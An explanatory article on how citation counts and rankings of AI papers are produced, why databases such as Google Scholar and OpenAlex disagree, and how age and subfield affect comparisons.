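# Citation Counts as a Measure of Influence in AI Research

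## Citation counts and the rankings built on them

A citation is a reference from one scholarly work to another. Researchers cite earlier papers to credit the source of a method, support a statement, compare results or dispute them. A paper's citation count is the number of works whose reference lists include it, according to one database on one date. Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications and the citations between them.

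AI researchers rely heavily on citation counts, partly because there are so many papers to sort. According to *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), NeurIPS, one of the field's main yearly conferences, has accepted more than 30,000 papers since 1987. Citation counts make it possible to rank them quickly. News outlets, search engines and companies publish lists of the most-cited AI papers, and many readers take a high place as a sign that a paper is important.

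Readers who consider a highly cited paper important may mean different things. They may mean its influence, which is the difference it made to later work, or its research quality, which is how sound, original and significant it is in the judgement of people able to assess it. Some go further and assume that it made AI systems more capable or safer. A citation count is the number of reference lists that include the paper, and how well it stands in for any of these things depends first on how the count is produced.

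### From reference lists to a number

Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index of 1964 was the first systematic effort to track citations, according to Nature's *The top 100 papers*. Its descendant, Web of Science, now competes with Scopus, Dimensions, Google Scholar and the free database OpenAlex, among others.

Citation databases all work in roughly the same way. Software collects documents, finds the reference list in each, and splits every entry into authors, title, year and venue. It then looks for a matching record in the database and, if it finds one, stores a link from the citing work to the cited one. A paper's citation count is the number of links that point to it. Matching is difficult because the same source can be cited in many forms. Google Scholar, which gathers articles from many websites, has encountered 959 different ways of referring to a single journal, the *Proceedings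 of the National Academy of Sciences*. Databases also differ in which documents they collect, so a paper's count in one can be more than twice its count in another.

Each citing work adds exactly one to a paper's citation count, whether its authors rebuilt the paper's model from scratch and improved on it or only mentioned the model in passing alongside eleven others. Counts also almost never fall, which gives older papers a head start that a fair comparison has to correct for.

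Citation counts are messier in AI than in most sciences because of how the field publishes. Elsewhere the journal article is usually the version of record, and a conference talk leaves little behind except an abstract. In AI the leading venues are conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning and CVPR for computer vision. Their reviewers assess full papers against a yearly deadline and return decisions within months, while a journal can take a year or more. The faster schedule suits a field whose results go stale quickly. Researchers also post preprints, manuscripts that have not yet passed review, on public servers such as arXiv, often around the day they submit them, and others start citing them straight away. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer architecture behind today's language models, went online in June 2017, and the conference that accepted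 it met in December. It has no journal version.

A database that covered only journals would therefore miss much of the field. Google's yearly ranking of venues includes journals from every discipline but conferences only from engineering and computer science, apparently for this reason. Google Scholar's *2016 Scholar Metrics Released* (2016) listed the preprint server arXiv and the economics working-paper series NBER among the sources it covered. The 2025 edition covers only journal articles and selected conference articles, though it still counts citations from any article in Google's index, including those published in places the ranking doesn't cover. Some of an AI paper's citations may therefore come from work that has not been peer reviewed, and some may predate the paper's own acceptance.

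### A few papers hold most of the citations

Citations follow a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which a few papers collect a large share of the total and most collect few or none. A small invented case makes the effect plain. Suppose ten papers appear at the same workshop and, five years on, have these counts:

950, 30, 9, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0

The ten workshop papers have 1,000 citations in total, so the mean is 100 per paper. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth papers, is 2.5. The top paper has 950 citations, or 95% of the total, and every other paper has less than a third of the mean. Without the top paper, the mean drops to 5.6, while the median only drops to 2. It is accurate to say that papers at this workshop average 100 citations, but no paper there has close to that number.

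Citations to conference papers are unevenly distributed. The *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, a personal project dated December 2025, reports that 27,550 NeurIPS posters (the ordinary tier of accepted papers) had a mean of 109.8 citations and a median of 14. Only 1.7% of NeurIPS papers had 1,000 or more.

The tier above posters, which NeurIPS calls spotlights, has 2,685 papers. Their mean of 192.9 citations is far above that of posters, but their median of 13 is slightly below. Much of the difference comes from one paper, "Attention is all you need", whose 184,033 citations are about 36% of all citations to the tier since the 1980s. Without it, the spotlight mean would be about 124.

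The medians in this dataset are probably a little too low. The newest papers are listed with a placeholder of −1 when they have no count yet, and the averages appear to include those placeholders, since rejected ICML papers have a mean of −0.3. Including them could not produce a fifteenfold gap between mean and median.

### The h-index

The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, summarizes the citations of an author or venue in a single number that one highly cited paper cannot dominate. It is the largest number *h* such that the author or venue has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

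If papers are sorted from most to least cited, the h-index is the last position where a paper's citation count is at least as large as its position. Google Scholar gives the example of a publication with five articles cited 17, 9, 6, 3 and 2 times. Its h-index is 3 because the third article has 6 citations but the fourth has only 3. The first three articles form the h-core, and their median citation count, 9, is the h-median.

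The invented workshop from earlier has an h-index of 4, since its fourth paper has 4 citations and its fifth has only 3. If its top paper had 5 citations instead of 950, the total would fall from 1,000 to 55, but the h-index would still be 4. This makes the h-index useful for describing the breadth of a body of well-cited work, but nearly useless for detecting a single paper that changed a field.

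It also rewards size, because a conference that accepts several thousand papers a year has far more chances to get papers past the citation threshold than a journal that publishes two hundred, even if the journal's typical paper is cited more. This matters for AI, whose conferences have grown very large.

### How the main rankings work

The best-known ranking of recent years appeared in April 2025, when *Nature* published a list by Helen Pearson, Heidi Ledford, Matthew Hutson and Richard Van Noorden of the 25 most-cited papers of the twenty-first century. Bela's *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* explains that they used each paper's median rank across five citation databases. A paper ranked first, second, second, fifth and fortieth, for example, has a median rank of second, and the fortieth place doesn't affect the result.

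"Deep residual learning for image recognition", by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, then at Microsoft Research Asia, ranks first. Very deep neural networks used to perform worse than shallower ones because the learning signal weakened as it passed through the layers. The four researchers added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which allowed networks of this design, called ResNets, to be much deeper. The paper had between 103,756 and 254,074 citations, depending on the database.

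Four of the ten most-cited papers of the 21st century are on machine learning, according to both *The most-cited papers of the first quarter of the 21st century* (2025) and Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*. In the 2025 ranking, the ResNet paper is first, and "Random forests", a 2001 paper on combining many decision trees into one predictor, is sixth. "Attention is all you need" is seventh, and the 2012 paper on AlexNet is eighth. AlexNet is the image classifier that set off the boom in deep learning, according to University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. The count falls to three if only neural networks are counted as AI, since random forests are not networks.

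Below the top ten, it is less clear which papers count as AI research. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025) identifies nine AI papers among the 25, but one of them describes lme4, a software package for fitting a standard kind of statistical model. Most researchers would classify that paper as statistics, which would leave eight.

*Nature* published a companion analysis, *Science's golden oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025), in the same week. For it, the bibliometricians Robin Haunschild, Lutz Bornmann and Andreas Thor went through tens of millions of references in papers published in 2023, using Web of Science, OpenAlex and Scopus, and again ordered the cited works by the median of their ranks. This table counts references from 2023 papers to works of any age, whereas the list of 25 covers only papers from this century and counts all the citations they have received since publication.

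| Work | What it is | Place among the century's most-cited | Place among works most referenced in 2023 | Citations from 2023 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep residual learning (ResNet) | architecture | 1 | 1 | 19,826–33,339 |
| Random forests | learning method | 6 | 8 | 6,266–12,294 |
| Attention is all you need | architecture | 7 | 3 | 9,395–19,348 |
| ImageNet classification (AlexNet) | architecture | 8 | outside top 10 | |
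| Deep learning | review article | 16 | outside top 10 | |
| U-Net | architecture | 11–25 | outside top 10 | |
| Scikit-learn | software | 11–25 | outside top 10 | |
| ImageNet | dataset | 11–25 | outside top 10 | |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | architecture | too old to qualify | 10 | 2,394–12,355 |

The two rankings differ in sensible ways. The transformer paper ranks higher by one year's references than by its lifetime total, as one would expect of a paper whose use was still growing. AlexNet shows the opposite pattern. LSTM, a 1997 design for modelling sequences such as text, was ineligible for the list of 25 but made the 2023 top ten.

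The ranges matter as much as the ranks. LSTM's highest count is five times its lowest. The order of neighbouring papers is also less certain than it looks in a numbered table. "Generalized gradient approximation made simple", a 1996 physics paper, came fourth in 2023, one place behind "Attention is all you need". But the physics paper's lowest count in any of the three databases was 14,338, while the transformer paper's lowest was 9,395, so the physics paper was well ahead in at least one database.

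Seven of the eight AI papers on *Nature*'s list present something other researchers can use. They cover four network architectures, a learning method, a software library and a dataset of labelled images. The eighth is a review, and none of the eight reports a discovery about the natural world. The rest of the list is also heavy with methods and software, and Slashdot points out that mRNA vaccines, CRISPR and gravitational waves are all absent. EMBL's *The usefulness of tools* gives an example from biology, DESeq2, a program for analysing gene activity, which came 18th. According to the University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists*, Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of both the AlexNet paper and the review, told *Nature* that AI papers rank so highly because a broad range of fields draws on AI research, progress is fast, and a great many AI papers are published that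 cite earlier ones.

Google ranks venues every year. Acharya (2025), in *2025 Scholar Metrics Released*, announced the edition that covers articles from 2020 to 2024 and counts citations from everything in Google Scholar's index as of July 2025. For each venue, Google computes the h5-index, which is the h-index of the articles from the last five complete calendar years, and the corresponding h5-median. It leaves out venues with fewer than 100 articles in that period. AI conferences now rank alongside leading scientific journals on this measure. CVPR rose from 20th overall in 2018 to the top ten in 2019, when *Nature* ranked first and *Science* third (Synced, 2019). The 2025 top ten includes both CVPR and ICLR. Some of that rise must reflect the growth of the conferences, for the reason given above.

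Venue rankings can also be used to find influential papers. Austin's *Google Scholar names its most influential papers for 2025* lists the six most-cited 2024 papers from the ten highest venues in Google's ranking, each with more than 1,000 citations. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, came first with 5,961 citations. MiniGPT-4, an open model that handles both images and text, built by a team of PhD students in Saudi Arabia, came second with 3,356. The list leaves out any preprint that was never published in one of those ten venues, however often it is cited.

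Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR Papers (2025-09 Version)* (2025) is one of many lists that the company generates automatically. It lists 15 papers for each year of the conference, chosen by citations from research papers and granted patents. Counting patents is unusual, and presumably favors work that companies have put to use. The company also covers other conferences, going back to 1980 for the general AI conference AAAI, and arXiv categories from 2010. It warns that its selections may leave out papers that won a conference's own best-paper award. Even so, its index page, *Most Influential Papers by Areas*, puts these citation-based lists under headings such as "CVPR Best Papers".

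Zeta Alpha, an Amsterdam company that makes a search engine for research, took more care over dates in its yearly list of the 100 most-cited AI papers. Its staff gathered candidates from the company's own platform and the Semantic Scholar database, checked by hand when each paper first appeared, usually as a preprint, and ranked the papers by their Google Scholar citation counts.

Hand-checking matters because automated rankings can make older papers look new. In late November 2026, ResearchBoard's *Most-cited papers*, an automated site that uses OpenAlex, listed the most-cited new papers of the last two years. The 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, led with 19,574 citations. Four of the top eight entries were surveys of research on language models that had been circulating as preprints since 2023. The site dates them by their journal versions, from 2025 and 2026,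 so they rank as new papers but keep the citations they collected as preprints. "A Survey of Large Language Models", second on the list with 8,747 citations, is dated 2026.

Rankings of people add up citations across a career, so a few heavily cited papers can account for much of a person's total. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a co-author of the "Deep learning" review, was the first person to pass one million citations on Google Scholar, according to Scientific American. More than 105,000 of them, about a tenth, are for a single 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks.

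### The case for counting

Defenders of citation counts usually start by pointing out how little work they take. Authors compile reference lists anyway, and a program can count the citations. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research at Stanford, publishes a database of standardised citation indicators that covers at least 100,000 scientists in 174 subfields. No committee could read the work of that many people, let alone do it again every year. *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (Ioannidis, 2026), the latest version, uses a snapshot of Scopus from 1 August 2026.

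The counts are also public. A reader who doubts a venue's h5-index can click on it in Google Scholar to see which articles produced it and who cited each one. Readers cannot check a reviewer's private opinion or an expert's list of favourites this way. Ioannidis gives transparency as a reason for releasing the data. He adds that some websites present it misleadingly, as "absolute evidence of excellence", and that a scientist who is missing from it may still do good work.

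Friendships, rivalries and schools of thought can bias an expert's ranking of papers, and outsiders cannot easily tell by how much. Citation counts limit the effect of one person's bias, at least for the most cited papers. A researcher who dislikes ResNets can withhold only one citation per paper they write, from a total of more than 100,000. The protection is much weaker for papers in the middle, where most are. The median NeurIPS poster has 14 citations, so a group that cites its own poster in each of its next five papers raises the count by more than a third. Ioannidis's database reports its figures both with and without self-citations, which helps with this problem but not with friends who cite each other.

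The strongest argument for citation counts is probably that they combine many judgements. Each citation is a choice by someone who was working on a related problem and had their own paper to defend. Bornmann, one of the three bibliometricians behind the 2023 table, says that studying cited references "reveals the really important papers for a community". Citations also accumulate as people use the work, whereas conference reviewers must decide before almost anyone has used it. In 2022 ICLR accepted the paper on LoRA, a way to adapt a large model to a new task with little compute, as a poster. By the end of 2025 it had 14,155 citations in the *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*. The most-cited paper among those ICLR chose in 2022 for oral presentation, its highest tier, had 3,956.

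Pooling many judgements works best when people make them independently. Citing authors are only partly independent, because they find papers through the reference lists of other papers and through rankings like these.

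## Why the same paper has different counts in different databases

"Attention is all you need" has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, according to Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. The OpenAlex figure cannot be a sensible estimate of how many works cite the paper, because each of the three databases used for the 2023 ranking recorded at least 9,395 citations from papers published in 2023 alone.

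The same study has a table of the most-cited papers in each part of AI, which lists the transformer paper with 21,210 citations, again from OpenAlex. Li and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. They may have collected the two figures at different times, or from different records of the same paper. OpenAlex switched to a completely rebuilt database in November 2025, adding 190 million works, and a month later users were seeing a count below 7,000 for the transformer paper. The 21,210 figure could therefore predate the rebuild, though that is a guess.

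ResNet's counts vary less. The highest of the five used for *Nature*'s list (about 254,000) is about two and a half times the lowest (about 104,000).

AI papers complicate every step a database takes to count citations: choosing which works to index, extracting their references, matching each reference to a record, and merging the different versions of each paper.

### Choosing which works to index

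A database counts a citation only if it holds the citing work, so its coverage limits its counts. *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (Haupka, Culbert and colleagues, 2024) compared 2023 copies of several databases, using works from 2012 to 2022 that had a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for a document. OpenAlex held 69.5 million of these works, Semantic Scholar 56.3 million, Scopus 31.9 million and Web of Science 23.5 million.

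The databases differ in size because they select sources by different rules. Scopus covers journals and other series with a registered serial number, plus one-off conferences and books. Web of Science keeps conference proceedings in collections separate from its journal indexes. OpenAlex includes preprint servers. Google Scholar, which was not in the comparison, indexes the full text of scholarly documents that its software finds on the web, including theses and reports, with less control over the quality of its sources. The transformer paper's count in Google Scholar can therefore include a preprint that cites it and never appears in a journal or at a conference, while its count in Web of Science usually will not.

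A larger database can still have large gaps in its AI coverage. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) found that OpenAlex had more publications than Scopus for 81% of the 2,032 journals compared. For *Cancer Research*, OpenAlex had 48,362 and Scopus had 2,562. The excess in medical journals like this one comes partly from conference abstracts and posters printed in supplements. But for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, one of the main AI journals, OpenAlex had only 91 papers from 2020 to 2025, while Scopus had 2,022. The gap is probably due to a lack of DOIs. Some of the missing articles may well be in OpenAlex as preprints, which don't count as papers in the journal.

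Databases' lists of conference papers are unreliable too. *MasterSet* (Ratul, Chen et al., 2026) compared the accepted papers listed on the websites of AAAI, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML with Semantic Scholar's records for the same conferences and years. Semantic Scholar left out 21,053 accepted papers and included 19,822 records that did not belong, such as workshop papers, duplicates, and whole volumes of proceedings listed as papers. Many of the missing papers are from 2024 and 2025, and their absence reflects slow indexing. That does not explain the errors for AAAI 2023, where Semantic Scholar missed 806 papers and added 1,231 spurious ones.

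Because Ratul and colleagues searched by conference, a paper they counted as missing may still be in Semantic Scholar as a preprint, and its citation count there could be accurate. But a list of the most-cited AAAI papers compiled using the conference label will omit it.

### Extracting the references

Databases get reference lists from Crossref, the nonprofit organisation that registers DOIs, where publishers deposit them, or from software that extracts them from the documents. Crossref does not check what publishers send.

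Borrego and Urbano (*OpenAlex*, 2025) found in November 2025 that 64% of the 271 million works in OpenAlex's main collection had no recorded references. Some of those works have no references, but others have references that OpenAlex is missing, such as the nine listed in the manual for the statistical software R. A paper with a missing reference list can still receive citations, but its citations of other papers aren't counted.

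Borrego and Urbano also cite a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications that OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science all index. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these publications, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million. OpenAlex has fewer partly because it is designed to drop a reference if the cited work has no record of its own, while Scopus and Web of Science keep it as a secondary entry that users can still count. This matters for AI because a good deal of what the field cites, including software and technical reports, was never published in a journal.

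Reading references from PDFs has other problems. Ratul and colleagues processed 153,373 AI papers with Nougat, a model that turns a PDF into structured text, and had to send about 6% of them to a second program because of known faults. Nougat sometimes renumbers the reference list, so that a mention in the text leads to the wrong entry, and sometimes misreads digits. These two faults affect studies of why a paper is cited more than they affect the counts, since the entries themselves usually survive. The team's software also discards any entry without a readable four-digit year. Most of these are captions or footnotes that Nougat has misplaced, but the software would also discard a reference to a forthcoming paper.

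### Matching references to records

Matching a reference to a paper is easiest when the reference includes a DOI. NeurIPS, which published the transformer paper, did not register a DOI for it, so references to it can be harder to match.

In December 2025, Srivatsa (2025) asked on OpenAlex's public forum, in *Older works referencing newer works*, why an article from 2020 seemed to cite a paper from 2025. Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University found that the article, in *Nature Communications*, had correctly cited the 2017 conference version of the transformer paper. But OpenAlex had added a DOI to that paper's record from LangTaoSha, a Chinese preprint server to which people had apparently uploaded copies, and had taken the 2025 date from there. Another user, Samuel Mok, found that the server had registered eight DOIs for the paper, all of which led to dead pages.

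Schubert concluded that OpenAlex was missing tens of thousands of citations. The false DOI may not explain all of them, but it shows how unreliable the record was. He suggested that OpenAlex could automatically flag any work with many citations from papers older than the work itself. He also found highly cited book chapters dated 2025 with citations going back ten or twenty years, so the transformer paper is probably not the only work affected.

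Matching errors can inflate counts as well. A paper on the feathers of birds of paradise, the first article in the 2018 volume of *Nature Communications*, has more than 7,000 citations on the journal's website. Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenCitations, a free citation index, have similar figures, while Scopus has 1,323, Google Scholar 584 and Web of Science 582. Retraction Watch's *Bug in Springer Nature metadata may be causing ‘significant, systemic’ citation inflation* describes a preprint by Tamás Kriváchy of the Barcelona Institute of Science and Technology, who thinks the cause is software that mishandles article numbers, which online-only journals use instead of continuous page numbers. The software can then credit a citation to article 1 of the volume, whichever article the author meant.

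Springer Nature, the publisher, replied that the conclusions could be misleading because of incomplete data. The bibliometrician Lokman Meho used Scopus to check four *Nature Communications* papers with more than 1,000 citations each, including the one on feathers. He found fewer than 250 genuine references to each. The exact cause is still unclear.

Some errors start with the citing authors or their publisher. A thread on the OpenAlex forum, *Publications with many more citations in OpenAlex than in other databases* (2025), traced one inflated count to articles whose reference lists contained the wrong DOI. Any database that uses those DOIs without correcting them will repeat the mistake.

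### Merging the versions of one paper

An AI paper often exists as a preprint, a conference paper and sometimes a journal article, and authors cite whichever version they found. Google Scholar groups the versions and gives them one count. Schubert found that it had grouped about 70 versions of the transformer paper. OpenAlex also tries to group versions, using an algorithm that matches similar records and sorts them by date. In the 2023 data that Haupka and colleagues studied, Semantic Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science all sometimes had several unlinked records for one article.

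Grouping a paper's versions is hard because preprint servers' metadata often lacks the links between them. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) reports that, according to arXiv's own metadata, 46.5% of its preprints had later appeared in a journal. The share rose to 69.6% when the study also searched for journal articles with the same first author and a similar title. Across the six preprint servers studied, this method found 556,639 published preprints that the servers' own data had missed. How similar the titles must be is a matter of judgement, because a loose rule merges different papers and a strict one fails to group versions of the same paper.

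When a database doesn't merge the versions of a paper, it counts their citations separately. Borrego and Urbano give the example of a *Nature* paper with two records in OpenAlex, one with 66,550 citations and one with 3,729. The journal's website lists 3,473.

Less famous papers have the same problem. In *Issue Report*, Nathan (2026) told OpenAlex that it had classed a journal article as a preprint. The article had 27 citations in Google Scholar, 23 in Scopus, 23 in Crossref, 20 in Web of Science and 2 in OpenAlex.

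Counts in OpenAlex can also change a lot in a few months, so they mean little without a date. Its rebuilt system creates records directly from repository metadata, according to *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*, a notice from its staff, and this gives it more copies to reconcile. One institution's 2024 publications had 305,670 citations when a user downloaded them in November 2025 and 377,643 in May 2026, according to *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*. New citations account for some of that increase, but the number of publications also rose, from 7,951 to 9,492, even though 2024 was over.

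### Five databases compared

The table lists the main differences. Its counts of works include only those from 2012 to 2022 that have a DOI, as in the comparison by Haupka and colleagues.

| Database | Works (millions) | What it covers | Versions of one paper | Access | Checking a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | not compared | scholarly documents found on the web | groups them | free to search, no bulk download | lists citing works, but shows only the first 1,000 |
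| Semantic Scholar | 56.3 | broad, strong in computer science | some unlinked duplicates | free data, with limits on commercial use | possible in bulk |
| OpenAlex | 69.5 | broad, including preprint servers | groups them, with serious failures | free data, no restrictions | possible in bulk, but records change often |
| Scopus | 31.9 | selected journals, conferences and books | some unlinked duplicates | mainly by subscription | possible for subscribers |
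| Web of Science | 23.5 | selected journals and conference collections | some unlinked duplicates | by subscription | possible for subscribers |

For a single well-known AI paper, Google Scholar is probably the best of the five, because it finds the most citing works and usually merges the versions. It is also the hardest to check, because no outsider can download all 206,819 works it lists as citing the transformer paper and see how many do. OpenAlex has by far the worst figure for that paper, but its records are open to everyone, so strangers on a forum could work out why in a day. Getting an error fixed takes longer. Borrego and Urbano mention a correction request from August 2025 that was still pending at the end of November.

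### How closely the databases agree

The largest comparison, in Wilinski's *The Science Data Lake* (2026), covers about 121 million papers. Wilinski linked the records of Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and the research dataset SciSciNet, and calculated how strongly their citation counts correlate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts in one source rise in exact proportion to those in another. The correlation was 0.76 between Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, 0.86 between OpenAlex and SciSciNet, and 0.87 between Semantic Scholar and SciSciNet.

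Wilinski calls the sources broadly consistent, and for most papers they are. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex differ by about four citations on average. The absolute difference grows with a paper's citation count, while the relative difference is about 20% for papers with fewer than ten citations and shrinks as counts grow. But the counts for some papers differ far more, including one with 257,887 citations in Semantic Scholar and none in OpenAlex.

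These correlations probably overstate how well the databases agree on AI papers. Wilinski linked records by DOI, so the comparison leaves out papers without one, which are the hardest for databases to match. SciSciNet takes its records from OpenAlex and its predecessor, so the agreement between SciSciNet and OpenAlex is partly agreement of a source with itself. Citations are also heavy-tailed, so a few very large counts can greatly raise or lower this kind of correlation, which makes it a poor guide to agreement on an ordinary paper.

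Citation counts from two databases can also be highly correlated even when the numbers are very different. If one database found exactly half as many citations as another for every paper, the correlation would be 1. Lovakov and Sterligov compared the numbers of publications, not citations, in OpenAlex and Scopus for 2,032 journals. The correlation was 0.948 when they compared only how the journals ranked by number of publications, but 0.770 when they used a measure that also penalises differences in the numbers themselves.

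### The defence of a single source

Li and colleagues know that OpenAlex undercounts some papers. They argue that the errors change absolute numbers but have little effect on relative rankings, because they used one database and one counting method throughout. This would be right if every paper lost about the same share of its citations. For example, if a database missed 40% of the citations to every paper, the ranking would be unchanged.

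The trouble is that papers lose different shares. Suppose a ranking uses the largest record that a database has for each of three invented papers:

- Paper A has 10,000 citing works. The database has split them between a preprint (4,500), a conference paper (3,500) and a journal article (2,000).
- Paper B has 8,000, split between a conference paper (5,500) and a preprint (2,500).
- Paper C has 6,000, all on one record.

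| Paper | Citing works | True rank | Largest record | Rank in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1 | 4,500 | 3 |
| B | 8,000 | 2 | 5,500 | 2 |
| C | 6,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 1 |

The database ranks paper C first and paper A last, the reverse of the true order, even though it used the same method for every paper. It ranks papers by *s* × *n*, where *n* is the number of works citing a paper and *s* is the share of them credited to its largest record. Paper A has 25% more citing works than paper B, so it ranks above B only if B's share is less than 1.25 times A's. B's share is 69% and A's is 45%, a ratio of about 1.5, so B ranks higher.

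Adding the records' citation counts gives the correct total in this example only because no work in it cites two versions of the same paper. In a real database, duplicate citing works need to be merged first, or some will be counted twice.

Li and colleagues' own table has the same problem. The transformer paper leads their list for machine learning with 21,210 citations. With the 6,466 they give elsewhere, it would be third, behind the papers on generative adversarial networks (9,420) and PyTorch, a programming library (7,370).

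The papers missing from Li and colleagues' table are more worrying. ResNet has 224,554 citations under the DOI of its CVPR version in *openalex scraper*, a copy of some OpenAlex records on Hugging Face. Li and colleagues cover CVPR, but ResNet is not among their five most-cited papers in computer vision, the first of which has 9,010 citations. Adam, a very widely used method for training neural networks, has 84,794 citations in the same dataset. It was an ICLR paper in 2015, and the study also covers ICLR, but OpenAlex records those citations under the preprint's DOI. Li and colleagues built their collection from the DOIs of conference papers, which would explain why Adam is missing from their table but not why ResNet is.

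Comparing large groups of papers is safer than ranking individual ones, because random losses of citations tend to even out over thousands of papers, but the losses are probably not random. ResNet has a DOI from its conference, CVPR, while the transformer paper and Adam have none from theirs, NeurIPS and ICLR. If this is typical of these conferences, a database will undercount NeurIPS and ICLR papers relative to CVPR papers, even if researchers use the same database for every paper. This could explain some of the gap between computer vision and machine learning in the study.

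### What median ranks repair

*Nature*'s answer to such disagreement, as Bela reported, was to take each paper's median rank across five databases.

Ranking papers within each database removes the difference in scale, because each paper is compared only with others in the same database. An average of raw counts would mostly reflect Google Scholar, which finds more citations for almost every paper. For the transformer paper, the average of 206,819 and 6,466 is about 106,600, which is far from the count in either database.

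Taking the median across five databases limits the effect of large, isolated errors, because two databases can be wrong by any amount and the median will still lie within the range of the other three. If OpenAlex alone had lost most of the transformer paper's citations, the paper's median rank would hardly change.

The method fails when several databases make the same mistake, which can happen because they often share data. The paper on feathers illustrates this, though with counts instead of ranks. Its median count across Crossref, Semantic Scholar, Scopus, Google Scholar and Web of Science is 1,323, at least five times the number of references that Meho could confirm. If OpenCitations, which gets much of its data from Crossref, replaces Google Scholar, the median rises to about 7,000.

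Gaps in coverage can also make most of the databases err in the same direction. A conference paper without a DOI is likely to lose citations in several of them at once, and if three out of five undercount it, the median will be one of the low counts. "Attention Is All You Need" may rank too low at seventh on *Nature*'s list for this reason. Taking the median doesn't merge split records either, so whoever compiles the ranking has to find and combine the versions of each paper in each database first.

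## Comparing papers across years and subfields

Some comparisons based on raw (unadjusted) citation counts would be unfair even if every citation were recorded correctly. A 2012 paper on image classification and a 2023 paper on web search have had different lengths of time to collect citations, from literatures of different sizes and from authors with different citation habits. Their raw counts reflect these differences as well as what each paper contributed. Bibliometricians therefore compare a paper with a reference set, usually papers from the same field and year, and call the result a normalised count. *Professional and citizen bibliometrics* describes this as standard procedure among specialists, who still agree on few of the details.

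### What a raw count mixes together

Age is the most obvious difference, since a paper from 2010 has had 14 more years to collect citations than one from 2024. The growth of the literature partly offsets this advantage. Ioannidis, Boyack and Wouters (2016) point out in *Citation Metrics* that far fewer papers could cite an influential old paper in its first few years than can cite a recent one.

Machine learning papers now cite far more work in total than they did in the 1980s. According to Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024. The average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022, then 56.4 in 2023 and 55.2 in 2024, a decline that remains unexplained. Multiplying papers by references gives a rough total of at most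 1,100 references in the 1987 papers and about 248,000 in the 2024 papers.

AI papers now contain far more references in total than they used to, but those references are spread over far more papers. The average number of citations per paper depends on how long reference lists are and how fast the field is growing. Suppose a subfield publishes 1,000 papers in one year and 2,000 papers three years later, and each of the later papers has 50 references, all to the earlier group. The earlier papers then receive 100,000 citations, an average of 100 each. If the subfield had stayed at 1,000 papers a year, the average would be 50. Two subfields with identical citation habits can therefore have very different averages because one is growing faster.

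A subfield's size alone does not change its average number of citations per paper, since a subfield twice as large has twice as many citing papers and twice as many papers to cite. Size does raise the number of citations the most popular paper can receive, because twice as many papers could cite it.

Citation habits differ most between distant disciplines. In the data behind *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, the average mathematics article has 2.4 citations and the average article in molecular biology and genetics has 20.4. Ten citations is therefore well above average for a mathematics paper but well below average for one in molecular biology.

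### Five subfields of AI

The most detailed comparison within AI is a May 2026 study by Li and colleagues. It covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, sorted into five subfields by conference.

| Subfield | Conferences | Papers | h-index of the conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 24,248 | IJCAI about 200 |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 28,934 | all above 350, CVPR 634 |
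| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 23,135 | ICML and NeurIPS 300 to 400, ICLR about 200 |
| Natural language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 7,280 | NAACL about 200 |
| Web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 23,025 | SIGIR about 200 |

Rangarajan and Krishnan collected 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024, more than Li and colleagues have for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together. The two datasets cover different periods, but Li and colleagues' machine learning group is almost certainly missing thousands of papers, probably because so many have no DOI. Any machine learning average from their data would describe only part of the subfield.

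Li and colleagues also fitted a curve to the citations in each subfield:

*y* = *C* × *x*^(−α)

Here *x* is a paper's rank by citations, *y* is its citation count, and *C* is the predicted count of the top paper. A larger α means that citations drop off faster from the top paper to the rest. The study's values of α are as high as 1,397, with an average of 1,200 for machine learning and about 900 for web and retrieval. These numbers seem to be missing a decimal point. If α were 1,397, the second paper in a subfield would have effectively no citations, because its count would be the top paper's divided by 2 to the power of 1,397. If α is 1.397, the second paper has 38% as many citations as the first, which is believable. With the decimal point restored, citations are more concentrated in machine learning (1.2) than in web and retrieval (0.9), where the second paper would have 54% as many citations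 as the first.

The printed values of *C* are harder to explain. They go up to 1,416,021, while the most-cited paper in the study's table has 21,210 citations. The cause may be the fitting method, since a straight line fitted to logarithms can greatly overestimate the highest values when most of the points are papers with few citations, or it may be another misprint.

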